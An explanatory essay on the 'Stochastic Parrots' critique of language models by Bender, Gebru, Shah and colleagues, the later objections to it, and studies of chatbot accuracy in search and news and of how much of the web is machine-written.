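# AI Ethics Scholars on Language Models and the Pollution of the Information Ecosystem

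## The 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper and its account of machine-written text

A language model is a system trained to predict pieces of text from the surrounding text. Today's chatbots, such as ChatGPT, add further training and tools to a language model. Since 2021, a group of scholars in AI ethics, the field that studies how artificial intelligence affects people and societies, have argued that the output of these systems makes it harder to find reliable information and to know whom to trust. They call that output synthetic text. They see the people, sources and tools through which a society makes, shares and finds information as an ecosystem of interdependent parts, and they describe synthetic text as pollution in it.

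The best-known members of the group are Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington; Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute; Chirag Shah, an information scientist at Washington; and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at Gebru's institute. Their argument starts with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which Bender and Gebru wrote with Angelina McMillan-Major, a doctoral student at Washington, and Margaret Mitchell, who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". They wrote it in autumn 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, while Gebru and Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team. Google forced Gebru out in December 2020 in a dispute over the paper (the company called it a resignation) and fired Mitchell in February 2021.

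Much of the paper is about the energy, money and poorly documented data that ever larger models use. The passages that made it famous are about how readers respond to fluent text that has no author.

### Form without meaning

The paper's view of what language models lack comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a 2020 paper by Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University. They argued that a system trained only on linguistic form has no way to learn meaning, however much text it processes. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, bytes, or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.

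They made this precise by defining meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to convey to someone. M contains the pairs (e, i) in which the expression e can evoke the intent i, and understanding an expression means recovering i from e. The training data of a pure language model contain a great many expressions but no intents, so on this argument the data hold no signal from which the model could learn the pairing.

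A thought experiment illustrates the idea. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages over an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands or anything on them, but it is good at statistics and in time learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and takes B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can answer acceptably with "Cool idea, great job!", a reply B often gave. Then a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no useful answer, because nothing in the messages connected the word "stick" to actual sticks. Its earlier replies worked only because A made sense of them herself.

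Bender and Koller limited this argument to systems trained solely to predict strings of text, a restriction that later debates often overlook. They allowed that a system could conceivably learn meaning if the text came with what they call grounding, such as photographs or records of whether a conversation succeeded. They even conceded that unit tests in program code, which pair inputs with correct outputs, offer partial grounding to a learner that can interpret them.

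In an appendix, they also gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and got back seven, six, ten, five and a piece of fiction. They argued that no pure language model could solve this problem. That prediction proved wrong almost immediately, when GPT-3, also trained only to predict text, appeared in mid-2020 and could add two-digit numbers.

### From fluent text to misplaced trust

Bender and colleagues adopted this account of what models lack and asked what happens when people read the models' output. They began by noting that readers make sense of text by working out what the writer believes, intends and takes for granted. Readers do this even with strangers, building a partial picture of whoever seems to be speaking.

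Behind synthetic text, on the authors' account, there is nobody to picture. The model has no communicative intent and no model of the world or of the reader's state of mind, since its training data never included the act of sharing a thought with a listener. Any coherence a reader finds in the output therefore comes from the reader. Here the paper introduces its phrase. A language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities and "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". (Stochastic means involving chance.)

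The harm arises because readers are used to treating fluent sentences as the words of a person or organisation accountable for their truth. Synthetic text can enter a conversation with nobody accountable for it, and readers will still extend their usual trust. Engineers can steer a model towards a topic or style, and a footnote in the 2021 paper contains a test for distinguishing such steering from communicative intent, which is whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of the output.

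The clearest real case in "Stochastic Parrots" is a translation error. A Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. The site's software translated it as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The software had replaced his greeting with a fluent sentence that nobody meant, and readers who knew no Arabic had no cue that anything was wrong.

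Bender and colleagues also traced how the web text that models learn from over-represents some people. GPT-2's training data came from links posted on Reddit, where 67% of American users in 2016 were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys found that 8.8 to 15% of Wikipedia's contributors were women or girls. The developers of one large dataset removed every page containing a word from a list of about 400, mostly sexual terms, which excluded pornography but also pages by and for gay and transgender people. A model trained on such material repeats its stereotypes, and readers who absorb them may act on them. The model's output then goes back onto the web, where developers collect it to train the next model. Bender and colleagues worried chiefly that this cycle would spread and increase prejudice. The effect of repeated retraining on the models themselves became a separate research question.

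"Stochastic Parrots" also considers people who want large amounts of text and do not care whether it is true. Its everyday example is term-paper services. Its serious example comes from McGuffie and Newhouse, two researchers of extremism, who prompted GPT-3 to write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist. An extremist group could fill a recruitment forum with such posts at almost no cost, so that a newcomer would seem to be among many like-minded people. McGuffie and Newhouse showed that GPT-3 could write the posts, but not that anyone had used them or that they would recruit anybody. Most of the sixth section of "Stochastic Parrots" is similarly a forecast, based on linguistics and a few cases, and made before the product that would test it existed.

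The remedies were mostly about planning. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to budget for documentation from the start and to collect only as much data as that budget lets them document. They recommended pre-mortems, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. They asked whether developers could watermark synthetic text so that software could detect it, and whether regulation could help. They also called work on imitating human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development". The same sentence asks developers to understand and model the effects first, in order to block foreseeable harm, so it does not call for a ban. ChatGPT and its rivals crossed that line within two years, and the industry did not adopt the documentation rule either.

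### What later training changed

People soon began using the phrase "stochastic parrots" independently of the paper. *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes seven claims that people make with it, including that models are mere tables of which word follows which, that they lack the internal operations that make up reasoning, and that they cannot take responsibility for what they assert. The essay treats the first claim as refuted and partly blames Bender and colleagues for it. This seems unfair, because their 2021 paper explicitly contrasted older models, which looked at five words or fewer, with newer ones whose output seems coherent over paragraphs.

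The more damaging objection uses Bender and Koller's own terms. Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, points out that developers now train leading models on images, audio and video paired with text. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that succeed, such as code that passes its tests, proofs that a checking program accepts, and answers that human raters prefer. This is grounding by the 2020 paper's definition, and far more of it than a few unit tests on GitHub provide. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) similarly argues that next-word prediction is one stage of training, and that the term fitted earlier models, when the later stages were just beginning to be developed.

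A defender can answer that the argument was only about pure text prediction. Read that way, it still holds, but it no longer describes the systems people use.

Even evidence from text-only models counts against the word "haphazardly". Gyges cites a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues, which found that networks trained on text and networks trained on images come to represent things in similar ways, more so as the networks grow. This would be a strange coincidence if text carried no information about the world. Bender and Koller had already granted that a network's internal representations capture aspects of meaning, such as which words are similar, but thought they captured too little to support building a coconut catapult. Gyges replies that text-trained models can explain how to build one, and adds an example from an early GPT-4, reportedly trained on text alone. Asked to stack a book, nine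 eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, it proposed laying the eggs in a three-by-three grid on the book, with the laptop flat on top of them. These examples show that models can learn a good deal about the world from form, though not that a model has anything it wants to convey.

Gyges also calls the 2020 argument circular because it defines meaning as a link to something outside language, then observes that the training data are language, so the premises already contain the conclusion. This is largely right, but the paper's problem is different from the one Gyges suggests. Bender and Koller went beyond definitions and predicted what models would be unable to do, and those predictions were wrong.

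Chatbots can now use tools, for example to look up whether a train has left. The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026), who reads the 2021 passage line by line and with sympathy, thinks this makes the system more useful but changes little about meaning, because the model receives the train's status as more text. Salvaggio finds it harder to accept the claim that synthetic text involves no model of the reader, because an industry tunes these systems to please an imagined reader. In Cybernetic Forests' *On flocks*, Salvaggio reports "stepping back" from the parrot frame for agents, which are systems that plan and act through many model calls.

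Two of the original authors returned to the phrase in 2026. Mitchell's post, *No, AI is not a stochastic parrot*, makes a narrower argument than its title suggests. According to *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, which quotes and summarises the post, Mitchell applies the term to language models but not to the larger AI systems built around them. Mitchell defends it as a guard against a bad inference, in which people associate fluent language with intelligence and so conclude that a fluent machine is intelligent. The essay objects that this was not the original argument. The objection is only partly fair, because the 2021 paper does warn at length that people infer a mind behind text, but it also states flatly that the models have no understanding.

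In a May 2026 post called *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Bender replies that the phrase is a description of what kind of thing a language model is, not a hypothesis. On this view, new capabilities cannot refute it. This defense works for the claim that the models are trained to predict text, but less well for "without any reference to meaning", which describes how the systems operate and could be wrong.

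### The claims that could fail

Bender's later papers with Shah went beyond description and denied that language models reason or understand text. *Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022) criticised Google's plans to answer search queries with language models. The Google researchers had listed reasoning about arithmetic, geography and time as an unsolved problem, which Shah and Bender called "a category error". They wrote that language models sometimes get such questions right only because they happen to put together relevant strings from their training data: "No reasoning is involved." Their 2024 sequel, *Envisioning Information Access Systems*, describes chatbots as lacking "any world model or understanding of the text they manipulate". This description covers systems fine-tuned on human preferences, which the paper mentions just before it, so it cannot be defended as a claim only about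 pure text prediction.

These claims are about how a model produces correct answers. If it does so only by reassembling strings from its training data, it should fail on problems whose answers nobody has written down.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model, which the company describes as a general-purpose reasoning model, disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that a suitable square grid was close to the best arrangement, with a number of pairs that grows only barely faster than n. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that the model found arrangements that do better by about one percent for every doubling of n. Over ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase in points, the gain is roughly ten percent, and it keeps growing without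 limit. The construction uses algebraic number theory, a distant field. The model kept the scale fixed and moved to richer and richer number systems, whereas the obvious approach of looking at larger and larger pieces of one number system leads back to Erdős's bound.

Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof and wrote a companion paper. One of them, Tim Gowers, would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation". Another, Thomas Bloom, credited the model with "superhuman levels of patience" and command of a vast range of techniques, and noted that the proof introduced no new geometric tools. Gowers had been relieved to learn that the result was a disproof, because one can imagine finding a disproof by persistence and trial and error, whereas a proof would have needed deep insight.

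On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers with further results, which it introduced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. One offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture in algebra, open since 1960. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI "has become remarkably good at proving theorems". In early December OpenAI posted six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The counterexample is a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?*, 2026).

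Bender and colleagues held in 2021 that the coherence of synthetic text lies in the eye of the beholder. Lean bears directly on this argument because it lets an author write out a proof in enough detail for a program to check every step. The program does not fill gaps in the proof, so a string of plausible symbols without a valid argument will not pass. About 45% of the October papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics.

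Someone still has to read the formal statement and confirm that it matches the one in the paper. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that looks right but is trivially false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number. Of 290 October results with Lean code, about 38 have formal statements that don't match the paper. The code for Lech's conjecture, for instance, covers only a corollary.

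So the claim that no reasoning is involved does not hold for the systems of 2026, unless "reasoning" is reserved for something that only humans have, such as consciousness or a place in the social practice of giving reasons. *Hunting undead stochastic parrots* notes that no capability could refute a claim of that sort. But the claim then doesn't help predict whether a model's answers will be right, which is what Shah and Bender had used it for.

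### Understanding and accountability

The parts of the 2021 paper that depend on models lacking understanding are hard to defend. One is the charge that researchers who chased scores on language tests were being "led down the garden path", since the methods that grew out of that work now prove theorems. Another is the claim that readers supply all the sense they find in synthetic text. Communicative intent is harder to judge. A model can solve Erdős's problem without intending to communicate anything, and solving it does not show whether training towards goals produces something like an intent.

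The rest of the paper needs no theory of machine cognition. A stereotype does its damage whether or not the model that repeats it understands it, and the same goes for the web text that carries it into the next training set. The extremist's forum even becomes more worrying as models improve. Gyges presses this point against the paper's admirers: ghostwritten student essays are a problem because models can write them, and people who insist that the technology does not work are badly placed to deal with what it does. (Bender's quarrel with researchers who fear catastrophe from AI turns partly on the same issue.)

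Accountability also depends on institutions, as the footnote about deploying organisations implied, and more capable models don't supply it. In mathematics, people have supplied it: nine people put their names to the companion paper on Erdős's conjecture, and OpenAI withdrew three of the October papers when a sign error turned up in them. An unsigned article on a website that publishes synthetic text by the thousand has no proof checker and no expert like Gowers to assess it. Its reader is still in the position the 2021 paper described, with a fluent text and nobody to ask about it, and the model's capability makes little difference to that.

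## The case against chatbots as search engines, 2021 to 2026

Search engines traditionally respond to a query with a list of documents for the user to read. In *Rethinking Search*, four Google researchers proposed replacing the list with an answer (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021). They argued that people with a question would rather consult an expert, and that having to choose from a ranked list burdens them.

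Search engines of the time built an index of the words in each document, used it to fetch candidates for a query, and ranked those candidates by relevance. Metzler and colleagues wanted a single language model to do all of this. Training the model on the documents would replace indexing, and generating an answer would replace fetching and ranking. The answer would draw on many documents and cite them, as a good Wikipedia entry does. They acknowledged the obstacles, calling the language models of 2021 "dilettantes" that made things up and could not cite supporting documents. By an expert they meant a system whose answers are as good as a human expert's, whether or not it understands anything.

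Google showed two similar systems that year. LaMDA, a chatbot, held a conversation as the planet Pluto. MUM was a model meant to answer questions such as how a hiker who has climbed Mount Adams should prepare for Mount Fuji.

"Situating Search", the 2022 paper by Shah and Bender, replies to all three. Its technical objection is that language models only manipulate the form of language, which makes them untrustworthy as sources, and that nothing in the proposed design ensured a reliable link between a generated sentence and the document cited for it. Its conceptual objection, which Shah and Bender call more important, is that people search for many reasons and getting an answer serves only some of them. This objection would hold even if the technology worked. They add that the Google researchers cited no evidence that anybody had asked for such a system, and call it "a technologist's dream".

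That last remark has proved wrong, since ChatGPT's popularity pushed the search companies to follow. But they built a compromise. *Answer Engines Redefine Search*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how current systems run a search, load the pages they find into a language model, and have the model write an answer with links, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. These systems still use an index, and a citation now usually points to a page that the system fetched. This weakens the technical objection but does not address the conceptual one.

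### Sixteen ways of looking for information

To show what a single answer leaves out, Shah and Bender used a framework that the information scientist Nicholas Belkin and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It describes any search by four choices, each between two options.

| Dimension | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Searching for something known | Scanning a list of items |
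| Goal | Selecting items | Learning about them |
| Mode | Specifying what is wanted | Recognising it on sight |
| Resource | The information itself | Descriptions of it |

Four two-way choices give 16 strategies, and a person may use several of them in one session. Someone buying a mattress might scan a shop's website to learn what mattresses cost and how they differ, then specify a size and price.

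Shah and Bender then matched a list of 20 searcher intentions to the 16 strategies and found that they fall under only five. Eight, such as finding the best option or checking whether something is correct, belong to scanning and comparing. Five belong to exact lookup, where searchers know what to ask for. The other seven involve filtering a set of results, learning about a field, or using results to work out what they need. Only exact lookup seemed to suit a chatbot, and even there Shah and Bender saw a danger in questions such as how much alcohol someone taking OxyContin can drink.

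They acknowledged that the matching was subjective. The matching also counts kinds of intention, not how often people have them. If most searches are lookups, a tool that suits one strategy could still serve most searches.

Shah and Bender's most developed example is a query for the phone number of a 24-hour advice nurse. The searcher lives in the United States and does not know that each nurse line serves only the patients of certain hospitals or insurance plans. A librarian who had met the question before would first ask about the person's insurance. A list of links shows the name of a hospital or insurer beside each result, so the searcher at least has a chance to notice that it matters. Shah and Bender expected a chatbot to produce digits formatted like a phone number, possibly not a real one, without mentioning who may call it. Many web pages tell "you" to call at any hour but seldom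 explain who that includes.

Bender told UW News that in March 2020 a friend who needed medical attention was unsure whether to risk going to the emergency room. Bender searched Google, saw snippets from several websites, picked a University of Washington phone number and passed it on. The friend waited on hold for a long time, then reached a nurse who could not help because the friend had the wrong medical plan. Bender blames the snippets and thinks plain links would have made the different plans obvious. That may be right, but the page did show several sources, and Bender, an expert searcher, still did not notice that the plans differed.

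Shah and Bender thought that a dialogue agent fit to replace the librarian would require "science-fiction level advances in technology". Chatbots can now ask users which insurer they have, but it is less certain that they do so when it matters. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored their answers to 22 of them. According to Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, many answers were accurate. But where rules differ among the four nations of the United Kingdom, several of these 2026 systems showed the advice-nurse problem by giving the rule for one part as if it applied everywhere.

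### Questions with a false premise

Shah and Bender identify three things that searchers lose when a chatbot replaces a search engine, including the sense that a question is still open. In 2021 Google responded to the query "What is the ugliest language in India?" with a snippet naming Kannada, which about 40 million people speak. Linguists would say that the question presupposes that some language is the ugliest, and that anyone who answers without objecting accepts this presupposition. Bender told UW News that language models "really can't" object to bad questions.

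This turned out to be wrong. In the summer of 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes putting the questions to chatbots and the largest search engines. Abu-Fadel's *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (2026) reports that every chatbot caught the false premise about the monastery. Across all the questions, the six chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge them in 12 of 180 responses, or 7%. The four search engines failed on 18 of 120 pages, or 15%.

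The two failure rates are not quite comparable, because NPR failed a search page only if its relevant links offered nothing but the false version. This lenient standard favours the search engines. A list of links does not include a correction to the question, and a loaded question tends to bring up pages written by people who share its premise.

The AI summaries that search engines place above their links did worse than the links. Google's summaries were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half the questions and failed on most of those. Google objected that the queries were rare and that many of the responses counted as failures still gave useful context.

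Results were much worse a year earlier. In August 2025, NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35% of cases, up from 18% a year before, as The Decoder reported. Between those two tests, the companies had connected their chatbots to live web search, and the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer had fallen from 31% to zero. Search let them answer questions about every story, but the material they drew on included propaganda. The 2025 and 2026 tests used different questions and different sets of chatbots, so they do not measure a trend.

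The chatbots' success also depends on people who publish corrections. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers, whose work Abu-Fadel summarises, found that models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of those that no certified fact-checker had addressed.

### Hidden sources and wrong answers

Chatbots can also hide the range of sources available. Shah and Bender imagine a tenant who asks, "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The web holds answers from local governments, religious and secular charities, and predatory companies. A list of search results shows these side by side. A chatbot may blend any of them into one paragraph, so the tenant never learns how many kinds of help there are or which kind the advice came from. Metzler and colleagues had suggested giving a range of answers to controversial questions.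 Shah and Bender reply that knowing views differ is of little use to someone who can't see who holds each view and how well supported it is.

The remaining loss is the simplest. A chatbot may state something false, and the searcher then follows it into a dead end.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is one of the largest international studies of problems in AI assistants' answers about news. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put a common set of 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and editorialising. At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by inaccuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.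 Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant, mostly because of its sourcing.

Some of the errors were elementary. Weeks after Pope Francis died, three of the assistants named him as the current pope, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Of the answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant errors, and some of the quotations seem to have been invented.

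Several features of the study make the 45% figure hard to interpret. The journalists began each question by asking the assistant to use their own broadcaster's material where possible, so the sourcing score partly reflects how well the assistant followed that request. The broadcasters have a commercial and professional stake in the result. Nobody rated what a reader would have learned from the first page of search results for the same questions, and Shah and Bender's argument depends on that comparison.

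The assistants were also improving. In the BBC's own data, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% six months later, although the BBC had by then switched from mostly paid versions to free ones. The share with significant accuracy errors fell less, from 31% to 25%.

Researchers have since run similar studies on newer models. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 factual questions over two weeks in February 2026, drawn from same-day BBC reporting in six regional services, including Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) summarises the results as large differences between regions and "acute fragility under imperfect prompts". The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 news questions.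 Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, whom Abu-Fadel cites, found that the pages linked in Google's AI summaries did not support about 11% of the factual claims beside them. A careful reader can catch such an error by opening the link, so the harm depends largely on whether readers do.

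### Friction and clicking

Shah and Bender's 2024 paper, *Envisioning Information Access Systems*, argues that designers have removed too much effort from search. It calls for some friction, meaning a small amount of effort that gives people a chance to question the results, refine what they are asking and learn. It says that showing the source documents for retrieval-based answers reduces the risk somewhat, but that only user studies could establish how often people click through to check.

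Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) is based on browsing data that 900 American adults let an app record in March 2025. Pew reran their 68,879 distinct Google searches in April to see what each results page contained, and found an AI summary on 18% of the pages. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without.

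These figures fit the claim that summaries discourage reading, but they do not prove it, because Pew did not assign the summaries at random. Google showed one for 8% of searches of one or two words and for 53% of searches of ten words or more. Someone who types a full question may want a single fact and leave once they have it, with or without a summary. Clicks also do not measure what anyone learned. Reeves (2026) notes in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. These users may be more curious, or they may overstate how often they click.

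I think the more awkward number for Shah and Bender is the 15%.

Even without a summary, people clicked a result on only about one visit in seven. Some searchers compare several sources and learn from the comparison, but most visits to a results page do not involve this. Shah told UW News that "do your own research" are the four most dangerous words, because for most people that means typing in keywords and clicking on whatever confirms their biases.

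Friction also hinders some people more than others. *Envisioning Information Access Systems* itself cites a study in which 89 adults with varying health literacy looked for information with and without a conversational agent. When the task was to find a clinical trial that met certain criteria, 33% of those with low health literacy succeeded with the agent's help, and none succeeded with the search engine alone. The low-literacy group was only part of a small sample, and the agent guided people's searches, more like a librarian than a chatbot that writes the answer. Still, the effort of searching taught these people nothing, because it stopped them from finding the trial.

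The 2024 paper sets four conditions for a beneficial and safe use of synthetic text:

- only the form of the language matters, not its content;
- the fluency of the output would not mislead anyone;
- people can identify and filter out bias and hateful material;
- the developers built the model without data theft, exploitative labour or profligate use of energy and water.

Almost no uses meet all of the paper's conditions. The most promising cases it gives are asking how to express something in a programming language and finding a film or term whose name one can't quite recall, and it leaves the last condition unresolved for both. Yet content plainly matters in both cases, since a wrong film title is useless. They are fairly safe because the user can quickly check the result by running the code or looking up the title. Ease of checking would be a better first condition than the paper's, and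 it would admit many more uses.

### A chatbot that is always right

Bender has since taken the conceptual objection further, stating on a slide in *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, a November 2024 lecture, that "even a hypothetical 100% correct searchbot would be a bad information access technology". *Information is Relational*, a newsletter post from May 2024, explains why with the example of a medical query. Ordinary links might lead to the Mayo Clinic, the commercial site WebMD, the television doctor Dr. Oz and a forum for patients. A reader who knows these sources can judge how much to trust each one, and over time learns to assess new ones. The reader may also discover the forum and meet other people with the same illness. A chatbot could reproduce the information from all four sources without error and still not give the reader these opportunities.

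Bender also argues, in *Information literacy and chatbots as search* (2024), that a system that is right 95% of the time is arguably more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will trust it and fail to catch its errors. Over 100 questions, the better system makes 5 errors and the worse one 50. Even if users of the better system catch none of its errors, the worse system misleads people less often only if its users catch more than 45 of the 50, or over 90%. People that vigilant would probably stop using it. That may be Bender's point, but then the danger lies in how much people rely on a system and not in its accuracy.

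The claim about the perfect searchbot is too strong as a general statement, as Bender's own habits suggest. She told MIT Technology Review that she uses a voice assistant in her kitchen to convert units of measurement, a task that doesn't require comparing sources.

For harder questions, the case against chatbots depends largely on what "correct" means. A fully correct answer about the advice nurse would mention insurance plans, and one for the tenant would list the kinds of help available and warn about the predatory companies. Most of the harm in Shah and Bender's examples comes from incomplete answers, which better systems can fix. Benno Stein, a computer scientist in Weimar who has criticised direct answers on similar grounds, doubts that perfect technology would give perfect answers, because the world is complex and people forget this when they see a single reply. His colleague Matthias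 Hagen told the magazine that the answer to most questions is "It depends". A chatbot can also give that answer and explain what it depends on.

The remaining concern is whether readers get to know their sources, including the patients in the forum. Links give them a chance to do so, though Pew's figures suggest that people seldom take it. The chance is still valuable even if not everyone takes it. To establish that a chatbot was always right, someone would have to compare its answers with the sources, as the journalists in the EBU study did. Those journalists could do so only because they already knew which sources to trust.

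## Machine-written text spreading across the web, 2022 to 2026

Shah and Bender's *Envisioning Information Access Systems* describes the web as an ecosystem held together by trust. People looking for information want sources they can rely on, and people who publish it want to show that they are reliable. Synthetic media undermine both efforts. Good sources become harder to find, and readers who do find one may eventually not believe it.

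One of Shah and Bender's cases predates chatbots. In October 2021 a Twitter user compared Google's summary of a University of Utah page about seizures with the page itself. The page listed dangerous mistakes under the words "Do not:". Google's software left those words out and ran the list together as a paragraph, so the mistakes looked like first-aid advice. Shah and Bender class the summary as synthetic because the search engine presented it as the answer to a query. This stretches the term, since people at the university wrote the text and the software only removed its context.

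Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, banned ChatGPT's output within days of its release in November 2022. Users had posted thousands of answers that looked good but were often wrong. Only an expert reading carefully could tell, and the volunteers who checked answers could not keep up. When the company later reversed the ban, its volunteer moderators went on strike, and negotiations restored a fairly strict policy. Also in November 2022, the technology news site CNET quietly began publishing machine-written articles under the byline "CNET Money Staff", and the practice went unnoticed until January 2023. The articles contained many errors, although human editors had supposedly checked them.

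Synthetic material also spreads from one site to another. In August 2023 Bender shared a picture of a baby peacock from a Facebook group called NATIONAL GEOGRAPHIC, which has no connection with the magazine. Two friends told her it was fake. The next day she searched Google Images to see what a real one looks like, and found the synthetic picture and others like it prominent among the results. The author Jane Friedman found books, probably written with AI, on sale at Amazon under her name. The books also appeared on her profile on Goodreads, a book review site.

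In Shah and Bender's last case, an American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote or edited almost half of the Scots Wikipedia. Developers often train language software on Wikipedia, so tools for Scots may now reproduce the teenager's mistakes. If one person can do this without a language model, the case against language models depends largely on scale, which anecdotes cannot measure.

### How much of the web is machine-written

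Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the most careful estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, taken between January 2019 and August 2026, and ran software that detects machine-written text. They corrected for the detectors' mistakes using the rate of false alarms on pages from before 2022, when hardly anyone published such text, and the rate of misses on known AI text.

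*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published English-language websites from the Internet Archive. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for Pew, used the same archive but did not correct for errors. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, covered only new articles and lists in English.

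| Study | What it counted | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, if dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |

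The gap between 10% and 33% for English pages is surprising, because both groups used the same detector, Open Pangram. If the detector catches a share s of AI pages and wrongly flags a share a of human-written ones, it flags f = ps + (1 − p)a of all pages, where p is the true share of AI pages, so p = (f − a)/(s − a). The Pew study flagged 10% of pages, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%, and the detector caught 72% of AI text in one standard English test. That gives a true share of about 13%. For the true share to be 33%, the detector would have to miss more than 70% of AI pages.

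Missed pages probably explain only part of the gap. The two groups also set different thresholds and fed the detector different text. Visokay and colleagues used only the main text of each page and dropped pages where that text was shorter than 500 characters, while Pew Research Center used the whole body text. Nobody yet knows which figure is closer to what a reader would count as machine-written.

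The figures for new pages agree more closely, but they aren't independent, because all these studies rely at least partly on detectors from one company, Pangram. Only 10 to 15% of the pages in Pew's sample carried a publication date, and those may not be typical. Detectors also do much worse outside English. Open Pangram detected only 36% of the AI text in a multilingual test.

The studies disagree about the trend as well. Graphite finds that the AI share of new articles has stayed near half since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues find that the AI share of all pages has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 a year over the previous two years. If the machine-written share of all new pages had stayed at half, the overall share should rise more slowly as it approached half. Either publishers are replacing old pages faster, or the growth is in shop pages, business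 sites and other material that Graphite leaves out.

All of these figures include text that a person wrote and a model polished. A person is still accountable for such text, so none of the percentages measures pollution in Shah and Bender's sense. Measuring that would require someone to check the claims on the pages.

### Wikipedia and scientific papers

Wiki Education, a non-profit that trains new Wikipedia editors, ran 3,078 new articles from its programmes through the AI-text detector Pangram, which flagged 178 as machine-written. According to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (January 2026), about half the staff spent a month checking those 178 against their sources. They expected invented references but found them in only 7% of the articles. In more than two-thirds, they found plausible sentences that cited a real, relevant source that did not contain the information. In most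 of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

This is the best evidence for Shah and Bender's claim about trust. Citations are meant to show that a Wikipedia article can be believed, but the citations in these articles did not support the text. A reader who glanced at the reference list would have found nothing wrong. However, the staff did not check a comparable set of unflagged articles, and beginners also cite sources carelessly without help from a chatbot.

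Estimates for Wikipedia as a whole are lower and less certain. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, a 2024 study, flagged over 5% of new English articles as AI-generated, using detectors calibrated to wrongly flag 1% of older articles. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* estimates the effect of language models at about 1% in certain categories of article. In March 2026 the volunteers who run the English edition banned using language models to write or rewrite articles, with a few exceptions. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that editors "were being overwhelmed".

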